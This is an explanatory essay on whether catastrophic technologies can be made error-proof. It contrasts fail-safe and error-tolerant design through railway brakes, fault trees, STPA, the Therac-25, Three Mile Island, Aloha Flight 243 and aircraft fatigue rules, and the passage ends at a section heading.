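# Can catastrophic technologies be made error-proof? Fail-safe and error-tolerant design

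## What is the difference between preventing failures and surviving them?

Safety engineers try to reduce the harm that machines and structures do when they go wrong. They can try to prevent failures, or they can accept that some will happen and limit the damage. Most working systems combine the two approaches. The choice matters most for catastrophic technologies, in which even one serious failure would be intolerable. Large nuclear reactors are a common example.

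In *error-proof design*, designers try to prevent all harmful failures by foreseeing and removing every cause. *Fail-safe design* allows for foreseen failures and arranges for them to put the system into a preset safe state, one it can enter and stay in without causing harm. *Error-tolerant design* limits the harm from a failure, even one nobody foresaw, so that people can still repair the system and learn from what happened. Engineers and planners also call it safe-fail or safe-to-fail design. Train brakes show how the three differ.

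### One train, three designs

A railway that wanted error-proof brakes would inspect every hose, tighten every coupling, train every guard and then rely on the brake to work. Early continuous brakes, which the driver operated through a pipe running the length of the train, needed something close to this. In 1869 the American inventor George Westinghouse built one that sent compressed air through the pipe to the wheels. Railway Wonders of the World explains that if the train broke in two and tore the hoses apart, the air escaped and the brake was useless.

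Simple, non-automatic vacuum brakes had the same weakness. On 12 June 1889 an excursion train of 15 vehicles, full of Sunday school children, stalled just short of the top of a hill near Armagh in Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear ten vehicles so that the engine could take the train on in two parts. Cut off from the engine, they were held only by the brake in the rear van and some stones under the wheels. They ran back about a mile and a half into the next train. The Board of Trade's inquiry report, *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, lists 78 dead and 260 injured. Hansard's *Great Northern of Ireland Railway Company* records an MP asking whether an inspector had told the same company, 11 years before, that an automatic brake would have prevented a similar collision.

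Westinghouse had already produced an automatic brake in the early 1870s by reversing the logic of his first design. Each car carries its own reservoir of compressed air and a control valve, and the pipe connecting the cars stays under pressure while the train runs. When the pressure in the pipe drops, the valve lets air from the reservoir into the brake cylinder and the brakes go on. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe, and a burst hose or a parted coupling has the same effect. ASME, the American society of mechanical engineers, describes the system as fail-safe for this reason. After Armagh, Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, which provided for passenger-train brakes that are "self-applying in the event of any failure in the continuity of its action". Some railway managers had resisted. Hansard quotes the chairman of the London and North Western Railway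 as doubting that any man in his senses would risk trains with a self-acting brake. One drawback of such a brake is that a leaking hose will stop the train even when the leak endangers nobody.

The automatic air brake also doesn't protect against every failure. One American patent, *Automatic air-brake*, describes what happens if a tap on the hoses between cars is knocked shut. The driver can no longer brake the cars beyond it, and their brakes don't apply automatically because the pipe there keeps its pressure. The patent proposes a second pipe and a warning signal. British engineers long used the word "fail-safe" loosely, and Peacock (1968), in *Fail-safe provisions in braking and application to A.P.T*, remarked that nobody had ever defined it precisely.

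A more recent accident shows a larger gap. On 21 October 2024, a train near Talerddig in mid-Wales failed to stop in a passing loop, ran about 1,080 metres too far and collided head-on with another train. According to *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026), the final report of Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), the rails beyond the loop were exceptionally slippery and ran steeply downhill, so the train did not slow even with its brakes on. The industry already knew that rails could be slippery, but its standard on overruns excluded such conditions. According to the guidance, designers of track and signalling could not reasonably cater for them, and sanding, clearing vegetation and careful operation were better remedies. Fail-safe design therefore covers only the failures that designers both foresaw and chose to provide for.

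Once the brakes had lost their effect, the passengers' safety depended on the carriages. The trains collided at roughly 39 and 11 km/h with 37 people aboard. One passenger died and four people suffered serious injuries. The passenger compartments kept their basic structure, although the collision crushed one driver's cab. The carriages are an imperfect example of error-tolerant design, because their builders had not worked to any specific crashworthiness requirement. Modern standards set out collisions that a vehicle must withstand. Designers can make a carriage strong without knowing whether a collision will result from a brake fault, a slippery rail or a signaller's mistake, because the strength helps in each case.

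The designer still needs some idea of how the failure will unfold. The passenger who died struck the edge of a table designed to a standard with no injury criteria. Whether seat belts would help also depends on what happens in the crash. British rail researchers had advised against them, reasoning that belts would hold people in place while the sides of a carriage caved in. RAIB replied that the passenger areas had not caved in at Talerddig or in an earlier derailment at Grayrigg, but it doubted that belts would ever pass a cost-benefit test.

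Fail-safe design therefore falls between the other two. Like error-tolerant design, it accepts that parts will break, and like error-proof design, it relies on a list of failures drawn up in advance. It also requires a safe state to exist. A train can stop, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, so its designers must aim for systems that keep working after a fault (*fail-operational* systems). Even for a train, the safe state depends on circumstances. The vehicles at Armagh were stationary before they rolled away, and at Talerddig, RAIB concluded that stopping the second train would have made the impact less severe but would not have prevented it.

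### The ecologists' use of the words

"Fail-safe" has a different meaning in ecology and urban planning. Jones, Holling and Peterman's 1975 working paper, *Fail-Safe vs. Safe-Fail Catastrophes*, used it for a policy meant to ensure that nothing goes wrong. A "safe-fail" policy assumes that failure is inevitable and is meant to reduce the harm it does rather than its frequency. Their colleague W. C. Clark had coined both terms in 1974. Engineers would call the first kind of policy error-proof and the second error-tolerant. Westinghouse's brake fits neither category well, because it is designed for broken hoses but for little else. From here on, "fail-safe" has the railway engineer's meaning.

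Jones and colleagues had a substantive claim as well, which is that making a collapse rarer can make it worse. Their model has a quantity people want to keep high, such as the coral on a reef, and a fluctuating pressure on it, such as the number of coral-eating starfish. The coral holds up until the pressure passes a threshold, and then it collapses. In the simplest mathematical form of such a system the threshold *W* and the height of the cliff edge *h* obey

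*W* = 2*h*³,

and the total drop is 3*h*. Suppose a manager alters the system so that it withstands eight times the pressure. The collapse becomes much less likely, but when it comes the drop is twice as deep.

Perhaps this should not worry a designer much if the measure is expected loss, which is the probability of collapse multiplied by its cost. Jones and colleagues concede that because the threshold grows with the cube of the height, the cost would have to rise extremely steeply to offset the lower probability. But they don't recommend minimising expected loss, because it gives poor answers for both survivors and victims. They also caution that the curves of a real system may not match those of the model.

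Their stronger evidence comes from the field. In eastern Canada in the 1950s and 1960s, foresters sprayed insecticide against the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that strips fir trees. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, reports that the spraying protected the paper industry for a time and encouraged it to build more mills, but left the forest open to a more intense and extensive outbreak than any before. He describes a similar pattern in African grassland, where wild herds grazed in bursts, which preserved a mixture of productive grasses and deep-rooted, drought-resistant ones. Steady cattle grazing favoured the productive grasses, so the land could no longer withstand a drought and might turn abruptly to scrub.

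Holling drew on such cases to distinguish two kinds of resilience. *Engineering resilience* is how strongly a system resists disturbance near its normal state and how quickly it returns to that state. *Ecological resilience* is how much disturbance the system can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system. Managers can increase engineering resilience while reducing ecological resilience. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky later drew a related contrast between anticipation and resilience.

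The lesson applies only partly to machines. An air brake, unlike a forest, does not change its composition in response to control. Holling himself offered warm-blooded animals as a counterexample, since they have flourished while holding their temperature within a narrow band very close to the lethal limit. He did find that they give up some tolerance in exchange, surviving internal temperatures across a range of about 20 degrees, compared with about 40 for cold-blooded land animals.

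Planners have since applied the idea to cities. Kim, Carvalhaes and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging SETS resilience capabilities for safe-to-fail infrastructure under climate change*, contrast oversized storm drains with roads that engineers deliberately lower and reinforce, so that water from an extreme storm floods the road and drains into wetland. The water does less damage, but traffic stops. A limited failure still harms somebody, and Kim and colleagues stress that planners who choose such a failure must also decide who bears the harm.

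### How engineers build in safety

Practising engineers seldom pick a single strategy. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the literature of safety engineering and sorted them into four groups:

- *Inherently safe design* removes a hazard instead of guarding against it, for instance by using fireproof materials rather than keeping flammable ones cool.
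- *Safety reserves* make a structure stronger than its expected load requires.
- *Safe fail* provides for what happens once something has gone wrong. The handle that stops a train when the driver's grip relaxes is a familiar device of this sort.
- *Procedural safeguards* govern what people do, through training, maintenance and the reporting of incidents.

The first group belongs only partly to prevention, because reducing a hazard also limits the damage a failure can do. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) counts a design as inherently safer if it reduces the hazard until the consequences are tolerable.

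An engineer who applies a safety factor of 2 to a bridge designs it to carry twice the greatest load it is expected to meet. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, lists five things such a factor guards against: heavier loads than expected, weaker material than expected, a faulty theory of how the structure fails, an unknown way of failing, and human error. An engineer can often give probabilities for the first two, although data are scarce for extreme loads and unusually weak samples. The other three concern mistakes in the calculation or the theory behind it. Hansson doubts that any calculation can correct for the possibility that it is wrong, but spare strength still helps protect the bridge against such mistakes.

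Hansson tests the point with a thought experiment. A shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and an analyst shows that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the outcome would then be disastrous. The argument is persuasive for lifeboats, but it gives no rule for when to stop adding safeguards, and the same reasoning would support a second set and then a third.

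A component's *failure rate* is how often it fails, measured per hour of use or per time it is called on to work. Engineers estimate this rate from experience, so it may not hold in a new setting. Human behaviour is even harder to quantify. For example, drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later.

*Redundancy* means having spare components or channels that do the same job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. The train at Talerddig had two systems for dropping sand on the rails to improve grip, which RAIB (2025) described in its interim report as "separate and independent". Neither system dropped sand; the automatic one probably had electrical faults, and the driver did not operate the emergency one. A failure of two redundant systems should be much rarer than a failure of either one, but only if nothing links their failures.

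In a *common-cause failure*, one cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once. A train has brakes on many wheels, but those wheels all run on the same rails, so a slippery stretch can make every wheel lose grip.

*Defence in depth* means several successive safeguards, each meant to work if the one before it fails. Sweden plans to put nuclear waste in copper canisters, pack them in clay and bury them deep in rock. The *Titanic* had a hull with sixteen watertight compartments but, because people thought it unsinkable, lifeboats for only about half of those aboard. Hansson concludes that a better early barrier does not justify a weaker later one. Something similar may have happened in Wales, where the signalling supervised trains continuously. This allowed smaller safety margins, which increased reliance on the sanders. RAIB found no evidence that any of the railway companies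 directly involved had recognised this.

Much of this knowledge came from accidents. Armagh led to a law on brakes, and RAIB made nine recommendations after Talerddig. Jones and colleagues saw in 1975 that it was becoming impossible to learn this way about the largest technologies, because nobody could propose a trial nuclear plant whose failure would teach engineers what they didn't know. When a failure would be too harmful to learn from, designers have to foresee it, find a safe state for it or keep it small. For some technologies, they may not be able to do any of these with confidence.

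## Can designers foresee every way a system can fail?

Engineers identify the failures that an error-proof or fail-safe design must handle by searching the design with formal methods, rather than by listing them from memory. Each method starts from a different place and tends to miss different failures.

### Searching a design for failures

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), which the US military adopted in the late 1940s, starts with the individual parts of a system. For a tank that a plant fills with liquid several times a week, an engineer lists each way each component can fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. For example, the level gauge might stick at a low reading, so the operator keeps pumping and the tank overflows. Many firms then score each entry from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to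 fix first. FMEA is a thorough way to find single failures but a poor way to find combinations of them, because engineers normally fill in each row of the table as if everything else were working.

To build a *fault tree*, an analyst asks what could produce an accident, then what could produce each of those causes, and stops at basic events whose probabilities can be estimated. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. An "or" gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and their probabilities roughly add if they are small. An "and" gate joins causes that must all occur, and their probabilities multiply if the causes are independent.

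In the tank's fault tree, an overflow occurs only if pumping continues past the proper level and the automatic cut-off also fails.

- Pumping continues too long if the gauge sticks (1 filling in 1,000) or the operator overlooks it (2 in 1,000), which makes about 3 in 1,000.
- The cut-off fails if its level switch is faulty (4 in 1,000) or its valve jams (6 in 1,000), which makes about 10 in 1,000.

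The chance of an overflow is therefore

0.003 × 0.01 = 0.00003

per filling. A plant that fills the tank 200 times a year should expect one overflow in about 167 years.

Now suppose that in one filling out of 10,000, a technician has set both the gauge and the switch against the same wrong mark. This common cause produces an overflow by itself, which raises the total probability to 0.00013 per filling, or one overflow in about 38 years. The tree gives the right answer only if the engineer thinks to add a box for the technician's error. Otherwise it gives one overflow in 167 years, and the engineer can't tell from the arithmetic that a box is missing.

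Accidents are harder to foresee when no part breaks. Suppose the gauge and the switch both measure depth by the pressure at the bottom of the tank, and the plant changes to a lighter liquid. Both will then read low, and the tank will overflow. An analyst looking for broken parts would find none, because the instruments still measure pressure as accurately as before.

Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) with such accidents in mind. Analysts first identify the losses they want to avoid. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. These controllers may be people, software, managers or regulators. For each command, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Then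 they look for reasons why a controller might do that. In the example, pumping is unsafe when the tank is full, and an operator might keep pumping because they believed it was half empty. Analysts who ask what that belief depends on would examine the gauge and might also consider the density of the liquid.

STPA prompts analysts to ask about working parts as well as broken ones, but they still need some luck to think of a specific possibility like the lighter liquid. The method also doesn't estimate probabilities, so it can't replace a fault tree for a regulator who wants them.

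### The Therac-25

Leveson's best-known case is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died, between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The great danger was that the strong beam would fire with no target in its way. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25's designers left much of the job to software.

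At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, a practised operator of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then changed it to "e" for electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and missed corrections made during that time. The screen showed the treatment she wanted, but the machine fired the wrong beam. It then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which did not explain the problem. She was used to minor stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second dose. A slower typist would not have triggered the fault. The earlier Therac-20's software contained the same error, but its interlocks prevented an overdose, and the only result was a blown fuse.

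In 1983, the manufacturer of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine drew a fault tree that left out programming errors, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them and that software doesn't wear out. The tree did include the computer selecting the wrong mode, with a probability of 4 in a billion, but Leveson and Turner found no justification for the figure. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the company suspected a faulty switch and changed the design. It claimed the change had improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude, but more overdoses followed.

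Leveson thinks it is too narrow to explain this as a programming mistake, since programmers will always make some mistakes and correcting this one would not have made the machine safe, as the last overdose involved a different error. In her account, an accident happens when the controls over a hazard are inadequate, often because the requirements were wrong from the start. Nobody had required an independent check on the beam, and reports from hospitals did not reach people who would act on them. The code ran exactly as written, so a part can be perfectly reliable and still unsafe. Her account is fairly hopeful, because people can in principle find and correct bad requirements.

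### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce disasters however well people run them. He used "normal" to mean inevitable rather than frequent.

Perrow's leading example was the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. According to *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a university course summary of his argument, the accident probably began when about a cup of water leaked from a seal and set off a false signal, which stopped two pumps in the secondary cooling system. Emergency pumps started, but valves closed for maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow. A repair tag hid one of the lights that would have shown the valves were closed. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open. The control panel indicated that it had closed, because the light showed only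 that the signal to close had been sent. All of this took 13 seconds. Coolant escaped through the relief valve for 140 minutes, until a third of it was gone, while the operators followed standard procedure and cut back the emergency water.

These faults were all ordinary, and engineers expect valves to stick. But ordinary faults can coincide in far more ways than anyone can examine. A plant with 10,000 components has about 50 million possible pairs and 167 billion possible groups of three. Even if each combination is extremely unlikely, some combination may still be likely to occur. If there are a billion possible combinations, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in a given year, the chance that at least one will occur is about 63 per cent.

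Perrow named two properties that make a system prone to such accidents. In an *interactively complex* system, parts affect one another in ways that people don't expect and can't easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, those effects spread quickly and automatically, leaving little time to intervene. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) illustrates the difference with a university, which is complex but loosely coupled, so the physicists can carry on if the sociology department collapses. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow rated nuclear plants high on both properties.

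Perrow also saw a dilemma in how to run such plants. Operators on the spot need the freedom to use their own judgement because the interactions are unpredictable, but somebody at the centre needs to co-ordinate them because the effects spread fast. He thought no organisation could do both well, and in the worst cases he proposed that we stop building such plants.

The theory applies to fewer accidents than its title suggests. Perrow himself did not count Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas leak or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as normal accidents. His main example, Three Mile Island, is also open to doubt. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that there was ample warning of that accident. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators there had also cut back the emergency water, so somebody could have foreseen the combination.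 The counting argument still holds, but it shows only that some unlisted combination will probably occur, and many combinations do little harm.

### What happened to Aloha 243

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, thinks Perrow conceded too much by holding that engineers should be able to avoid accidents with a single, straightforward cause if they test and inspect rigorously enough. Downer's counterexample is an airliner whose roof came off.

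On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 with 95 people aboard, levelled out at 24,000 feet on its way from Hilo to Honolulu. About 18 feet of the upper fuselage then tore away, and the rush of air swept flight attendant Clarabelle Lansing out of the aircraft to her death. Eight other people suffered serious injuries. The pilots landed on Maui with some passengers still strapped into seats exposed to the open air.

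Boeing had designed the fuselage to fail safely. The skin was 0.036 inches thick, and metal strips called *tear straps* reinforced it every 10 inches. A crack would turn aside when it met a strap, opening a small flap that let the cabin pressure escape. Passengers and crew would notice at once, and the aircraft would hold together. The design allowed for a crack up to 40 inches long, because Boeing expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade.

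Engineers had good evidence for this. They drove pairs of guillotine blades through pressurised test panels (12 inches wide according to Boeing's Maclin, in *Performance of Fuselage Pressure Structure*, and 15 according to Downer), and the skin flapped open as intended. Maclin also reports that in fatigue tests on the earlier 707, small natural cracks appeared at many rivets and linked up, but the pressure still vented safely. For the 737, Boeing pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times and found no major cracks. That was twice as many flights as it expected an aircraft to make, and more than the 89,680 the Aloha aircraft had made.

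The weak point was the *lap joint*, where one panel of skin overlaps the next by about three inches. The US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Boeing 737-200*, explains how it failed. On early 737s, glue was supposed to carry the load across the joint, with three rows of rivets to fasten it. The glue had to stay very cold until just before use. If it warmed too soon, or moisture condensed on it, it stuck badly or not at all. Water then crept into the gap, corroded the metal and forced the panels further apart. The load shifted to the rivets. The sharp edges of the rivet holes concentrated the stress, and tiny cracks started at one hole after another.

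Engineers call this *multiple site damage*. A tear strap can divert one long crack advancing through sound metal, but here the metal ahead was already cracked at many holes along the same line. Investigators concluded that the small cracks quickly joined into one too long for the straps to control. They inferred this from the rest of the aircraft and its history, because nobody recovered the missing section, which fell into the sea.

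### Downer's epistemic accidents

Downer calls Aloha 243 an *epistemic accident*, meaning an accident caused by a technical belief that people had good reasons to hold but that turned out to be false. He argues that engineers can learn about the world from a test only if it reproduces everything that matters, and they have to decide in advance what matters. In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, Downer (2019) calls this the "problem of relevance": testers can control only a limited number of the unlimited factors that might turn out to matter.

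Boeing's engineers believed that fuselages wore out according to the number of flights, so they repeatedly pressurised a test section that was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, badly glued and had spent its life in warm, salty air. To catch the problem beforehand, Boeing would have had to test many aircraft for decades, with every plausible manufacturing fault in every climate. The engineers could not discover their mistake through these tests because they had used the same mistaken belief to decide what to test.

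If Downer is right, fault trees have a more serious problem than omitted failures, because their probabilities can be wrong even when experiments support them. An analyst in 1970 could have drawn a branch for a large rupture and cited real experiments to give the tear straps a very low probability of failure.

Epistemic accidents also differ from Perrow's. They are more likely in novel designs than in complicated ones, since engineers know less about new materials. They tend to recur until someone finds the cause, as happened when two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within months of each other in 1954. Engineers also learn from them, whereas they learn little about valves when several happen to stick at once. Downer's explanation of how airliners became reliable builds on this learning.

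The lesson may not last. Downer wrote in 2010 that nothing like Aloha had happened since. In 2011 the top of a Southwest Airlines 737 failed after 39,781 flights, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports that checks on 136 aircraft worldwide found signs of cracking at rivets in five. The Southwest failure again involved cracking in a lap joint, but investigators traced it to faulty work when the aircraft was built, so the mistaken belief had not returned.

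### Was the Aloha accident foreseeable?

Downer denies that it was. He grants that the accident looks full of warnings in hindsight, but holds that before the event they were "invisible even to experts who were literally staring straight at them". Every working aircraft has blemishes and deferred repairs, and nothing marks out the few that will matter. The record tests this claim severely, because people had been finding trouble in that joint for 18 years:

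- In 1970 airlines first reported corrosion in the lap joints. Boeing dropped the design in 1972 and told airlines to inspect the older aircraft.
- In 1974 Boeing added a check for fatigue cracks, before anyone had found one in service. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, notes that Boeing had warned that prolonged flying with failed glue would cause them.
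- In 1984 Aloha itself reported the first such cracks in service.
- In 1987 a foreign airline reported more, and Boeing raised its bulletin to an alert covering all the lap joints. That October, its engineers found multiple-site cracking in a fatigue test.

The FAA then required inspections, but only of one pair of joints, known as S-4. The joint that failed was the left S-10. An FAA employee testified that the agency had relied on statistics showing that S-4 was the most likely to crack, and had considered how much work a wider inspection would involve. Aloha had already found a 7.5-inch crack in the left S-10 joint of another of its 737s.

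Aloha's maintenance made matters worse. Its flights averaged about 24 minutes, so its aircraft went through pressure cycles about twice as fast as Boeing had assumed when it recommended inspections by flying hours. Aloha split its major inspection into 52 packages and took eight years to complete them, so nobody saw the state of a whole aircraft at once. One inspector could not explain what signs of corrosion to look for. A passenger boarding Flight 243 noticed a crack in the fuselage but didn't tell the crew.

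In *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage. The board voted 4 to 1. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* (1989), the dissenting member, Joseph Nall, wanted to spread the responsibility across the whole airline system. Aloha's president said there was substantial evidence that the cracks were not detectable. The FAA later contradicted him on at least one joint, S-4, where it said the electrical inspection it had ordered would have revealed cracks that Aloha missed.

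Downer's case is strongest on the tear straps. Boeing had pressurised a retired 737 fuselage that had made 59,000 flights until it cracked. Even with small cracks at neighbouring holes, it opened safely in a flap. Engineers did not cut small notches along a lap joint until panel tests in 1989 and 1990, after the accident. The joint then failed suddenly once a 20-inch crack had formed. Maclin thought the amount of damage in some of these tests was perhaps unrealistic. But he also writes that during the 1980s Boeing was unsure what would happen if natural cracking were worse than it had been in the 707, so Boeing was less confident in the straps than Downer suggests.

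The accident was avoidable by April 1988, although probably nobody in the 1960s could have foreseen that the straps would fail. Preventing it required finding and repairing cracked joints, as Boeing had already recommended, and did not depend on knowing how the cracks would link up. The belief that the design was fail-safe also did harm here, because Boeing had classed a skin failure as damage that would be obvious and therefore left the skin out of a special inspection programme for older aircraft.

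Leveson's approach reveals a different fault, a controller without feedback. In late 1987 Boeing examined Aloha's fleet at the airline's request and reported the deteriorated condition of its most-flown aircraft, but the FAA inspector responsible for Aloha was denied access to the findings. An analyst could have found this fault without knowing anything about metal fatigue.

A belief that was reasonable when a system was designed may no longer be reasonable when the system fails, so designers may be blameless for a false belief that their successors should have corrected. Downer suggests that the Fukushima reactors flooded in 2011 because their builders had relied on the best seismology of their day. He accepts that any particular example will be contestable, and acknowledges there is a case that the science had moved on before the tsunami arrived.

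### High-reliability organisations

Perrow's critics at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than his theory would suggest. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin spent long periods watching people work in flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a large electricity company. Their article *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes a carrier deck where young crews, many of them new, launch and recover jets at short intervals beside fuel and weapons, but seldom have a serious accident.

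The researchers credited several habits. Crews trained constantly. Several people watched the same operation and listened to the same radio channels, so one could catch another's mistake. Even the lowest-ranking sailors on deck had the authority and the duty to stop flying if they saw something dangerous. People could report their own errors without expecting punishment.

Their most direct reply to Perrow's dilemma about control came from La Porte and Paula Consolini, who found in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991) that these organisations changed their structure with the pace of work. In quiet periods they followed the chain of command and written rules. When work sped up, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank, and in an emergency people switched to roles they had rehearsed. The same organisation can therefore be centralised or decentralised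 at different times.

The group selected organisations that were already successful, which limits the evidence. Without comparable organisations that had failed, it is hard to tell which habits led to their success. Leveson and colleagues objected in 2009 that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, with controllers keeping aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. If so, its record is weak evidence about systems in which nobody can create that slack.

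Scott Sagan, who tested both schools against the record of nuclear weapons, treated them as rivals. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never claimed accidents were fully preventable, and Downer also thinks the two schools are compatible. Their central claims fit together, since Perrow says that disaster will come eventually and the Berkeley group describes how people make it rare. Suppose 400 plants each have a 1-in-100 chance of a disaster every year, and better organisation cuts this to 1 in 10,000. The average then falls from four disasters a year to one every 25 years, so disasters become much rarer but still happen.

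The Berkeley researchers and Perrow disagree about redundancy. The Berkeley researchers saw spare people and equipment as a main source of reliability, while Perrow warned that each addition also makes a system more complex and creates new ways for it to fail. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on the system.

Vigilance also depends on having signs of trouble to notice. Aloha's inspectors had grown used to bulging skin and popped rivets, and the vigilance of an aircraft carrier crew might well have saved Flight 243. It would have helped Boeing's test engineers much less in the 1960s, because the new fuselage they were examining had nothing wrong with it.

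## How did airliners become reliable without being error-free?

Aloha 243 lost its roof despite a design meant to contain cracks, and later airliners have had hidden faults too. Flying still became much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide faced about one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, and about one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Flying became safer partly because engineers changed what they assumed about cracks.

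### Three rules for metal fatigue

A metal part that easily carries a load once may break after carrying it thousands of times, because each repetition can start a tiny crack or extend one. The oldest rule for dealing with this problem, called metal fatigue, is *safe-life* design, in which airlines retire a part before it is expected to crack. Engineers load a sample repeatedly until it breaks, then divide its life by a safety factor because parts that look identical can vary widely. If the sample lasts 60,000 flights and the factor is three, the airline scraps the part after 20,000. This is error-proof design because safety depends on the part never cracking in service.

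A test of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, gave a misleading estimate of how long its cabin would last. The company had pressurised a section of cabin about 18,000 times before it failed, but the two Comets that broke up in 1954 had made only about 1,290 and 900 flights. Investigators then repeatedly pressurised a complete fuselage in a water tank, and it burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. De Havilland had earlier used its test section to prove the cabin's strength at well above normal pressure. That overload had stretched the metal around the holes and left it compressed when the pressure came off, so cracks started later than they would in a new aircraft.

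After the Comet losses, designers relied more on *multiple load paths*. If one member breaks, the neighbouring members carry its load until somebody finds the damage. Aircraft engineers call this kind of structure fail-safe, although "fail-operational" would describe it better. US regulators accepted this approach in 1956 as an alternative to safe-life, but did not require manufacturers to calculate how long the neighbouring members would last.

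On 22 December 1969, an F-111, a US Air Force strike aircraft, lost a wing over Nevada after only about 100 hours of flight. A steel fitting had left the factory with a crack about two centimetres long that inspectors had missed. The crack grew by less than half a millimetre in flight before the fitting snapped. Safe-life tests offered no protection against this because they measured how long a part without defects would last.

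The air force responded by cooling each F-111 to about −40 degrees, which made the steel more brittle, and loading its wings. Any fitting that survived could contain only small cracks, so engineers could calculate how long the aircraft might fly before the cracks became dangerous. By 1974 the air force required designers to assume that a new aircraft already had cracks. In this approach, called *damage tolerance*, engineers assume that a crack exists and arrange to find it before it becomes dangerous.

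Civil regulators followed after a Boeing 707 freighter lost its right tailplane while approaching Lusaka, Zambia, on 14 May 1977, killing all six people aboard. The tailplane had a spare load path, but the main one had been cracking for thousands of flights, and when it broke, the rest gave way before anyone noticed the damage. British investigators found that the recommended inspection would have revealed a member that had broken right through but was poorly suited to finding a partial crack. About 7 per cent of the other 707s of that type that were checked had cracks in the same spar. In 1978 the FAA made damage tolerance the normal rule for large airliners and kept safe-life for parts such as landing gear, whose steel can break from a crack too small to find reliably.

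### Working out when to inspect

To set an inspection schedule, engineers need to know how fast a crack grows. They usually start from a law that the American engineer Paul Paris and his colleague Fazil Erdogan published in 1963:

d*a*/d*N* = *C*(Δ*K*)ᵐ

Here *a* is the size of the crack, *N* is the number of times the load has come on and off, and *C* and *m* are constants that engineers measure for each metal. Δ*K* is the range of *stress intensity*, which describes how severely each cycle strains the metal at the crack's tip. For a crack through the middle of a wide sheet, with *a* as half its length and Δσ as the swing in stress,

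Δ*K* = Δσ√(π*a*).

A longer crack therefore has a larger Δ*K* and grows faster. If *m* is 3, adding up the growth from a detectable size *a*₁ to a critical size *a*₂ gives

*N* = 2(1/√*a*₁ − 1/√*a*₂) / [*C*(Δσ√π)³].

Suppose that *C* is 10⁻¹⁰ in units of metres and megapascals, which is roughly right for aircraft aluminium, and that each flight stresses the sheet by 100 megapascals. Inspectors can reliably find a crack 8 millimetres long, so *a*₁ is 0.004 metres. The sheet breaks when the crack reaches 50 millimetres, so *a*₂ is 0.025. The crack takes about 34,000 flights to grow from 8 to 50 millimetres. If the manufacturer orders an inspection every 11,000 flights, inspectors will get at least three chances to find it.

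The result is sensitive to its inputs. If the real stress is 20 per cent higher than assumed, the crack grows faster and the sheet breaks at a shorter crack length, about 35 millimetres, so the 34,000 flights fall to about 17,000. The number also falls by roughly half if inspectors miss cracks shorter than 16 millimetres, because a crack takes about half of the 34,000 flights to grow from 8 millimetres to 16.

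Damage tolerance is error-tolerant in that the engineer needn't know whether a crack came from the factory, corrosion or a dropped spanner. But somebody must still know where to look and what load the metal carries. The simple calculation also treats each crack as if it were alone, whereas the cracks in Aloha 243 joined up. In 2010 the FAA ordered manufacturers to set a limit on the total flights or hours for each large airliner. Airlines may not fly the aircraft beyond that limit without new evidence about such cracking, so the rule brought back a form of safe-life for the whole aircraft.

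### One failure in a billion hours

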